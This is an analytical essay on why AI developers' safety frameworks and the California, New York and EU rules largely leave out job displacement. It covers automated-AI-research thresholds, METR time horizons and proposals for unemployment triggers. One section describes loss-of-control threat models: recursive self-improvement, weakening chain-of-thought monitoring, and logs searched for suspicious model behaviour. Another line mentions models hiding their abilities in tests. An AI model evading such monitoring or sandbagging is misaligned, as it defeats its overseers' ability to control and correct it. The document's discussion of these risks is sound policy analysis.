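OpenAI calls a risk net new if nobody could bring about the outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021. Job loss seems to fail this test clearly, because it has happened on a large scale without AI. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, which is about the number needed for $200 billion in lost earnings.

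But OpenAI doesn't apply such a strict reading to its other categories. Criminals were attacking computers and states were building biological weapons long before 2021. OpenAI tracks these dangers because AI might let a novice do what used to take an expert, or let one group attack far more targets. The equivalent for jobs would be AI displacing workers in dozens of office occupations at once, for a few dollars a task, without anyone having to build factories or ship goods.

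By that reading, whether job loss is net new depends on its scale. The decline in translators' work isn't, since Google Translate was already holding back their employment in the 2010s. Job loss would be net new if accountants, programmers, call-centre staff and paralegals all lost work within a few years, leaving none of them an obvious place to go. People displaced by Chinese imports, by contrast, could in principle move into office work, which was growing.

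### Whether the harm could be undone

OpenAI's last criterion is the hardest for job loss to meet. It requires that people feel the severe harm immediately, or that no feasible measure could remedy it.

Displacement is rarely immediate, whereas a pathogen or a cyberattack can do its damage in days. The gap in young people's employment took years to reach 19%, and most of it came from jobs that employers never filled. Gans and Goldfarb's model allows for a sudden switch to automation, but even then firms would need months to reorganise, and their competitors would follow at different speeds.

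Lost income also seems remediable, because governments can replace it. In 2020 the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits within weeks of the first lockdowns. It did far less for people who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, and the main federal programme for workers displaced by trade stopped certifying new groups of workers in 2022. The framework gives no indication of how OpenAI would treat a harm that governments could remedy but don't.

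OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "iterative deployment", in which the company releases models gradually and adjusts as it sees how people use them. This approach suits slow, reversible harms, but it suits job displacement less well than it seems to, because by the time employment records show a problem, employers may have reorganised around the model and young people may have chosen other careers.

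Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a much stronger case for irreversibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from January 2025. They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people's interests as well as they do. Part of their answer is that firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so these people can put pressure on an institution by withholding what it needs.

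If AI can do the work more cheaply, that pressure weakens. A state that gets its revenue from automated firms loses less when it ignores citizens who no longer earn much. Competition pushes reluctant institutions in the same direction, because a company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in another. People with less money have less political influence, for example, and so less chance of changing the rules that are costing them money. All of this can happen without an AI system seizing power, and people may be unable to regain their influence by the time they want it back.

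People who trust democratic governments have a good answer to the worry that losing work would mean losing political influence. Citizens would still have votes, and an economy with abundant cheap labour would have more to share out. Pensioners already live largely on what others produce, yet in many rich countries politicians are more afraid of them than of any other group.

Pensioners, however, live among a large majority who still work, and most people think pensioners have earned their pensions. States with large oil revenues may be a closer comparison, because their income depends little on most citizens' work. Many are autocracies whose rulers spend on citizens when it suits them. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but it was a stable democracy with strong institutions before it found oil. If that comparison holds, redistribution is likely to work when a country sets it up before workers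 lose their leverage, and much less likely to work afterwards.

This argument applies when AI can replace most human labour. The loss of two million jobs would be a far smaller change, and would leave nearly all American workers with as much leverage as before. Displacement could therefore become severe, in OpenAI's sense, long before it became irremediable. A company whose framework covers only harms that are both severe and irremediable can reasonably leave out the kind of job loss that is likely in the next few years.

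Developers would find it harder to leave out the kind of job loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The ability that would make it possible is very close to OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, and the company has announced that Astra probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to protect individual agency and humanity's control over its future. If doing work that others need helps people keep that control, the same reasoning extends to jobs.

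### If one developer held back

Anthropic makes a different argument, about catastrophic risk in general. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It gave up that approach because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

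The policy now has two sets of measures, one that Anthropic expects to take regardless of its rivals and a more ambitious one that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. Google says some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but promises to remain more protective than that rival.

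The argument is even stronger for job loss than for weapons. Suppose a developer with a quarter of the market refuses to sell AI agents for call centres, and nine in ten of its customers buy them from a competitor instead. The number of agents in use falls by only 2.5%. A delay of a few months can give defenders time to repair their software against a dangerous hacking tool, but it would do little for a call-centre worker who needs two years to retrain. Developers could hold back together, but an agreement among rivals to withhold a profitable product might well break competition law.

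Even so, the collective action problem is only a reason for a developer not to halt alone, and a framework can include other measures. Anthropic still has thresholds for biological weapons, although its rivals' models could help a terrorist too. It could treat displacement in the same two-part way, with its own plan to measure the problem and warn governments, and a recommendation for what everyone should do if displacement became severe.

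### Saved labour is the product

The companies don't give commercial reasons for leaving out job loss, but they may have them. Employers pay for AI largely because it saves labour, and they would have little reason to buy a model that couldn't replace any human work. A displacement threshold would therefore restrict what developers are trying to sell, whereas removing a model's ability to build weapons improves the product for nearly all customers.

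It is also unclear what safeguard a developer could apply once a model had crossed it. OpenAI sorts its safeguards into those against malicious users and those against a misaligned model, and an insurer that automates its claims department involves neither. The model is doing what the insurer asked, and the insurer is breaking no rule. The three kinds of safeguard that OpenAI lists against malicious users all fit badly:

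- **Refusal.** A model can decline to help with a pathogen and still answer nearly everything else. It has no way to pick out the requests that cost someone a job.
- **Monitoring.** A developer can see that an insurer processes thousands of claims a day. It can't see whether the insurer has laid people off or taken on more customers.
- **Restricted access.** OpenAI can reserve dangerous abilities for people it trusts. It could in theory sell only to employers that promise not to cut jobs, but it would have to audit their staffing, and those employers could go to a competitor.

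A developer also cannot easily keep the savings from automation while preventing the job losses. When a clinic uses AI to write its letters, patients get cheaper care because the clinic spends less on secretaries. Most measures that would reduce the harm, such as retraining or payments to those who lose out, depend on governments rather than on changes to the model. This supports OpenAI's remark about "systemic or societal" solutions, regardless of OpenAI's commercial interests.

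It is unclear how much of the omission is commercial. Developers do sometimes accept large costs for safety. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The criteria that would exclude job loss were also probably not a pretext for protecting revenue, because OpenAI had used them to drop persuasion, which is not the main thing it sells. But the delay to Astra ended with safeguards and a product launch. A threshold for displacement might leave a developer unable to launch, because no technical fix would make the model acceptable to sell.

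OpenAI writes in *Our principles* that it expects periods when it will have to work with governments to solve "serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". But it doesn't specify what would start such a period, so nobody could hold the company to that promise if millions of people lost their jobs.

Anthropic's omission of job loss also affects the regular risk reports it promises, which are to explain whether the dangers of its models "are justified by corresponding benefits". A report that includes cheaper work among the benefits should also include lost pay among the costs. At present, a report could describe the gains from automation without mentioning the people who lost income because of it.

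OpenAI's criteria can justify keeping job loss out of the tracked categories, but they don't explain its absence from the framework's second list, the research categories. That list is for abilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It currently includes a model's ability to work for long periods without direction, to hide what it can do in tests, and to help with nuclear weapons. For each entry, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements, and to publish summaries where it can. It already does much of this for AI in the workplace, through GDPval and its studies of how organisations use AI. Adding job displacement to the list would take little extra work and would not require OpenAI to hold back any product, but the group that advises on dangerous models would have to review the evidence on jobs periodically and consider whether the framework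 should change. OpenAI may want to avoid that discussion for commercial reasons, or it may regard employment as a matter for its economists.

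## Automated AI research: the work that safety frameworks already track

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have thresholds for AI that can do the jobs of their own researchers, but not for AI that can do other people's jobs. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on whether AI could replace its whole research staff, and at what price.

### Thresholds written in terms of staff

| Threshold | What the AI can do, or has done | Main safeguard |
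|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
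| Anthropic, automated research | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Much tighter security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3 |
| Google, automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4 |

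Google's security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

OpenAI's High level describes AI that helps researchers, while Anthropic and Google each describe AI that could replace them. The cost limits also differ. An AI developer might pay five times a researcher's salary for AI that works faster, but an employer would have little reason to pay $300,000 a year to replace a bookkeeper who earns $60,000. A threshold for job displacement would therefore need a cost limit closer to Google's, or lower.

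OpenAI calls a superhuman research agent a "leading indicator" of the Critical level and faster AI progress a "lagging indicator", and either is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic also accepts evidence of either ability or results. An equivalent rule for office jobs would combine a test such as GDPval with payroll records.

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one year. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind its models by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81. Anthropic also requires it to be "plausible" that automation, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, is a substantial cause. This is a low standard of proof, and the evidence on young office workers would probably meet it, since AI may well explain a substantial part of their 19% shortfall in employment.

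### The harm is loss of control

These thresholds are meant to address safety risks, not to protect researchers' jobs. OpenAI fears that new abilities and dangers could appear faster than its staff can find and contain them, until people lose control of the AI. Anthropic adds that all the other threats in its policy would then develop very quickly. Google worries that someone who stole such a model could use it to build far more powerful ones.

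*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the process behind these fears, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. AI helps build a better model, which helps build the next one, and work on aligning the models with human intentions may not keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, one of the main ways to check on it, is becoming less reliable.

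To counter that threat, developers protect the model from theft, monitor what it does inside the company, and test whether it has dangerous goals. Anthropic wants an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also recommends that all frontier developers adopt controls that even their own chief executives can't get around.

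None of this would help a researcher who lost her job to the model. Pachocki wants people to stay involved in improving AI for the sake of control, but a small number of supervisors might be enough for that.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR runs an agent on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of the same tasks against the clock. It then fits a curve to the agent's results. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

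$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^b}$$

where $T$ is the time horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $T$, the probability is one half.

When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If $b$ were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added much longer tasks, and the doubling time on METR's original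 plot was four months.

A model's success rate can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also warns that a long time horizon does not mean a model can automate jobs. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear way to score the answer. The people it times are new to the project, so they work more slowly than someone who knows it well.

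For the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which is harder to score than its other tasks. Its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Designing such tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so a model with a very long time horizon may still be far from replacing a whole research staff.

### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI can measure automation on real work because it keeps records of the tasks its researchers delegate to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed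 which tasks they delegate, so the figures don't show how much of the rise comes from better models.

If the agents had a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks and $b$ were 1, the formula would predict 84% success on a three-hour task, nearly twice what OpenAI recorded. The agents' horizon on OpenAI's own work is only about three hours. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI estimates how long a person would need and counts a task as a failure if someone had to step in. But METR's warnings would suggest a gap in this direction, and anyone forecasting job losses from time horizons should expect a similar one in other workplaces.

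Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI (2026) sorted the agents' work using a list of AI research tasks that Epoch AI had modelled on O*NET. The list runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use of the agents had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of it.

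By mid-August, the agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six researchers with agents can do the work of ten without them, so each is about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and most respondents probably didn't imagine being cut themselves.

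### Whether anyone has crossed a threshold

No developer appears to have publicly said that it has reached any of these thresholds. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds close to the assistant described in OpenAI's High threshold, but OpenAI did not connect the two in its announcement.

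Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold. Its public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

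METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

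Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" part of its threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

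Anthropic's earlier report, from February, fared worse. METR (2026) found in May that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents, and had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it.

The employer in these disputes has records of nearly everything in its workplace, yet whether it passed a factor of two still depends on the choice of benchmarks. Economists studying accountants have much less evidence than this employer does.

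### Who could do the same for accountants and call centres

A developer can see the work in its own laboratories, decide what the AI may do there, and apply safeguards it has prepared. OpenAI did all of this in August, when it restricted Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. The computing hardware assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so limiting one model didn't reduce total research computing much, even with a single company in charge.

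An AI developer sees the requests that accountants send to its model but not the rest of their work. An accounting firm could see much more, especially if it bills by the hour, because it could use its timesheets to compare how long an audit takes with and without AI. Firms also decide which tools to use and how many graduates to hire. But a firm that found its audits taking half the time would have no duty to respond in any particular way, and might hire fewer graduates.

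Call centres are easier to observe. Operators typically log how long each contact lasts, whether it solved the problem, and whether the customer had to speak to a person. The share of contacts that AI resolves alone would be a close equivalent of OpenAI's 46%. The AI system's supplier might have that number too, but the operator and its clients control the staffing.

Governments could support the workers who lose out, but they don't see the logs or run the workplaces. So for both occupations, no single party meets all the conditions that a developer meets in its own laboratories, although someone meets each one.

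### Research as an early sign for other office work

AI research is worth watching for early signs of disruption in other fields because developers' staff can use new models before anyone else, and they use them heavily. Faster research would also lead to better AI for every kind of office work, so it could help cause job displacement as well as precede it.

A rough calculation shows how much notice this might give. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether time horizons follow similar trends outside software. METR found similar exponential growth in other areas, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some other job is $r$ times shorter than in software, and both double every $d$ months, the job is behind by

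$$\text{lag} = d \times \log_2 r$$

If horizons double every four months, a horizon ten times shorter lags by about 13 months, and one a hundred times shorter lags by about 27 months. Two years' notice would be useful, even to a government that needed to set up a retraining programme.

AI may not improve at accounting as quickly as it does at AI research. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Computers can also check some accounting work, such as whether a ledger balances, but not a judgment about whether a client's explanation for a late payment is honest.

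Cost is another difference. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about ten times the daily pay of someone who earns $60,000 a year. Most office jobs would need far less AI, and prices may fall. But heavy use at OpenAI is evidence of what AI can do on a very large budget, and an employer replacing a bookkeeper will want to spend less than the bookkeeper's salary.

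This warning would have come too late for some workers. Call-centre headcount peaked in December 2023, more than a year before METR published its first time horizons, and demand for freelance writing fell even earlier. Many customer queries take only minutes to answer, so employers didn't need AI that could handle a day's work. Time horizons are more likely to be a useful early warning for auditors, lawyers and others whose assignments run for days or weeks. Their employers could start recording, as OpenAI does, how often AI finishes such an assignment without help.

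Even extensive automation need not lead to immediate job losses, as the example of AI researchers shows. OpenAI roughly estimates that the time its researchers spent working on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, which it attributes partly to new hires. However, AI developers want an unusually large amount of additional research, and few businesses would buy that much more bookkeeping because it had become cheaper.

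## What California and EU rules ask developers to assess

No law in California, New York or the European Union explicitly requires AI developers to assess whether their models will put people out of work. The two states define the risks they regulate too narrowly to include ordinary job loss. The EU's definition is broad enough to include it, but each developer initially decides whether job loss counts.

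### A billion dollars of damage from a single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, which was previously voluntary. The framework only has to address "catastrophic risk".

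AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Either must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
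- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Job loss is excluded for reasons other than the size of the harm. If an established worker loses about $84,000 after a layoff, as estimated earlier, the losses from 12,000 layoffs would exceed the $1 billion threshold. That threshold is 1/200 of the smallest sum that could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

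Job loss doesn't meet the rest of the definition. It usually results from separate decisions by many employers, so there is no single incident. Even if one bank replaced 12,000 people with AI on the same day, their lost pay probably wouldn't count as property, because most American employees have no legal right to next year's salary. The model also wouldn't have done anything on the list, since processing loan applications is neither a crime nor an escape from control.

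Earlier versions of the bill were looser. One covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. "Course of conduct" fits gradual automation better than "single incident" does. A California Assembly analysis describes a version that counted damage to "rights in money or property". But the version MultiState quotes also required a "dangerous capability", so it probably wouldn't have covered routine office work either.

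A developer could add job loss to its California framework voluntarily, but the law gives it a reason not to. A large developer has to comply with its framework, and a violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A promise about jobs in a separate document wouldn't carry that risk. (California might not be able to enforce the promise anyway, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.)

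Routine updates to California's law are unlikely to fill the gap. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York copied California's definition

New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It was stronger than California's law but also left out job loss, because the harm had to involve weapons or a model acting autonomously.

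On 27 March 2026, the state replaced much of the Act before it had taken effect. The amended version drops the ban and copies California's definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended Act gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including the power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could try to ask developers which occupations use their models, but it would have to explain how the answers helped it carry out a law about weapons, crimes and loss of control. According to Cooley, the White House is also urging Congress to override state AI laws, so neither California's nor New York's rules are certain to last.

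### The EU's broader definition

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reproduces the Act's definition, which has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
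- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

This definition doesn't require a single incident, a minimum number of deaths or a criminal act. Mass displacement of workers would affect the market and society, and it could spread through thousands of products built on the same model.

The first part is harder to meet. Freelance writers began losing work to the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and free models can now do much more than those could. A harm that employers can cause with an old, cheap model isn't specific to the most advanced ones. But if accounting firms start replacing auditors only when a model can work reliably for several days without help, the first model able to do that would bring a risk that earlier models didn't. So even a strict reading of the definition could cover future job losses among auditors or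 lawyers, while excluding most of the job losses that have already happened.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, including software that screens job applicants. Those rules cover how the software treats applicants and workers, but don't require an assessment of whether AI will replace them.

### Four named risks and a duty to look for others

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

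Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks. A signatory first lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code includes economic security among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" for this list. The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

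To help with that decision, the Code adds six contributing characteristics to the three parts of the legal definition. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it:

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the model's reach
- materialises quickly
- triggers other risks
- is hard to reverse
- needs only a few actors or events to set it off.

Displacement has the first two characteristics and perhaps the fourth, since people who lose their incomes may also lose political influence. It clearly lacks the last, but a risk doesn't need all six, so a slow harm can qualify. OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, exclude a slow harm unless it has no feasible remedy.

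The Code also asks signatories to extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. A developer could do this for employment with its own usage data, for example by estimating what would happen to call-centre jobs if companies kept handing customer queries to AI at the present rate.

A developer that judged job loss to be a systemic risk would have to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, keep monitoring after release, and set criteria for an acceptable level of risk. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based mainly on capability. For other risks, a developer can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable, so it could base a threshold for job loss on how many employers had automated a kind of work.

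A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. No safeguard prevents displacement without also removing the savings from automation, so developers have a strong incentive to decide at the start that the risk of displacement doesn't qualify. They would more readily accept a duty only to measure and report displacement.

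### How the economy moved through the drafts

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) acknowledged that for some risks "only risk assessment might be feasible", not mitigation, at the level of the model provider. Job loss fits that description well, but the independent experts who wrote the Code never put it on their main list of risks.

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) lists six main risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The lists of risks in the first, second and final versions of the code don't mention jobs, but all three refer to the economy.

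| Version | Main risks | Reference to the economy | What signatories had to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 6 | Economic security and economic stability | They "may" consider it when looking for further risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 5 | Economic stability | They "commit to considering" it |
| Final Code, July 2025 | 4 | Economic security | They "will draw upon" it when listing possible risks |

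The second draft also said that the experts had chosen the main risks partly by considering whether major international reports recognised a risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown in practice that parts of it could be assessed. The case for including job loss would have been weak on the last criterion in December 2024, when exposure scores existed but GDPval and the Anthropic Economic Index didn't. It would be stronger now, although none of these measures has proved to be a reliable forecast.

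The third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), was narrower because it moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights into an optional list. The digital rights group CDT criticised the change in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT inferred that the experts now counted a risk only if it came directly from capabilities specific to the most advanced models. It objected that these models can also amplify existing harms through the scale of their use. CDT was writing about discrimination and privacy, but the same argument would apply to the replacement of office workers.

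Nobody seems to have made that argument as forcefully for jobs. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter with the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, defended fundamental rights and the protection of children but didn't call for adding job loss to the list.

According to the letter, one reason given for the third draft's approach was to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Developers' frameworks leave out job loss, so a code that followed them closely was likely to leave it out too. The Code is therefore weak evidence that independent experts considered job loss and found it unimportant.

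The final Code was broader than the third draft in one respect, because signatories must draw on the examples when they list possible risks. But in a statement published with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to apply the rules only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the Commission does so, a developer could leave out job losses that older models would cause anyway.

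### OpenAI lists only the four

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

OpenAI's list of systemic risks consists of the four in the Code. OpenAI uses a single definition for both laws, covering "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and gives California's 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident as an example. The section on identifying risks doesn't mention economic security or society as a whole. It describes a process that draws on internal research, outside experts and government agencies, but doesn't reveal whether OpenAI considered job loss and rejected it.

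OpenAI may have explained this privately. Under the Code, a signatory gives its full framework to the EU's AI Office, which can also ask for records of key decisions. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI studied a risk and dismissed it or never considered it.

The AI Office could ask OpenAI how it considered the risk to economic security. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission planned to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, with powers that include requests for information. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the evidence shows no mass displacement so far, but it would find it harder to argue that the risk was too remote to put on the initial list.

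### Documents that name employment

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments, discusses labour market effects as a systemic risk in both its 2025 and 2026 editions. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the panel, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. The report uses "systemic" more loosely than the AI Act, which limits the word to risks from the most advanced models. It can do so because it summarises evidence and places no obligation on developers.

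China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which also mentions employment, is only guidance, so a developer that ignored it wouldn't be breaking a law.

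## Proposals to act when economic indicators cross a set level

Politicians and AI companies have proposed many responses that would begin once job losses passed a certain level. Most would require governments to pay benefits or raise taxes. Others would make employers report how AI affects their workforce. Very few would restrict what AI developers can release.

### Safety nets that expand automatically

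OpenAI proposed an automatic safety net in a policy paper in April 2026. According to Quartz, once measures of AI-related displacement passed defined limits, the government would start paying income support, cash and wage insurance (which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job). Congress wouldn't need to pass a new law each time, and the extra help would wind down as the labour market recovered.

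OpenAI hasn't committed to a specific level. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* mentions "defined thresholds" without giving a number, and *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's introduction to the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Critics in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

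Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) was also vague, offering several ideas for further study. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) gave rough unemployment levels for action. At about 5%, the government would open investment accounts for citizens, because savings need years to grow. At about 10%, it would extend benefits and expand retraining. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the government would replace lost income for the long term and look for new sources of tax revenue. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly.

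Alex Bores, the New York politician behind the RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. He compares it to fire insurance in *AI Is Moving Fast*. Payments would start after a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or fast productivity growth without new jobs. He wants economic conditions to start the payments, "not political discretion", but he doesn't give a level for any of the three.

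The bills in Congress are more precise. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes one that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026. Wyden argues that the current system is "brittle and out of date" and that Congress should fix it before the next crisis. *UI section by section summary* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office, describes an earlier proposal that would react much sooner.

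| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bennet's office | Unemployment of 5.5%, or 0.5 points above its low of the past year | 13 more weeks of benefits | Not enacted |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployment of 8.5% | Benefits for up to 52 weeks | Introduced; Republicans control the committee |
| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 10% | Longer benefits, retraining, rules on the pace of displacement | Company proposal |
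| OpenAI | Not specified | Cash, training, wage insurance | Company proposal |
| Bores | Falling participation, squeezed wages, or productivity growth without jobs | Direct payments, retraining, AI oversight | Campaign proposal |

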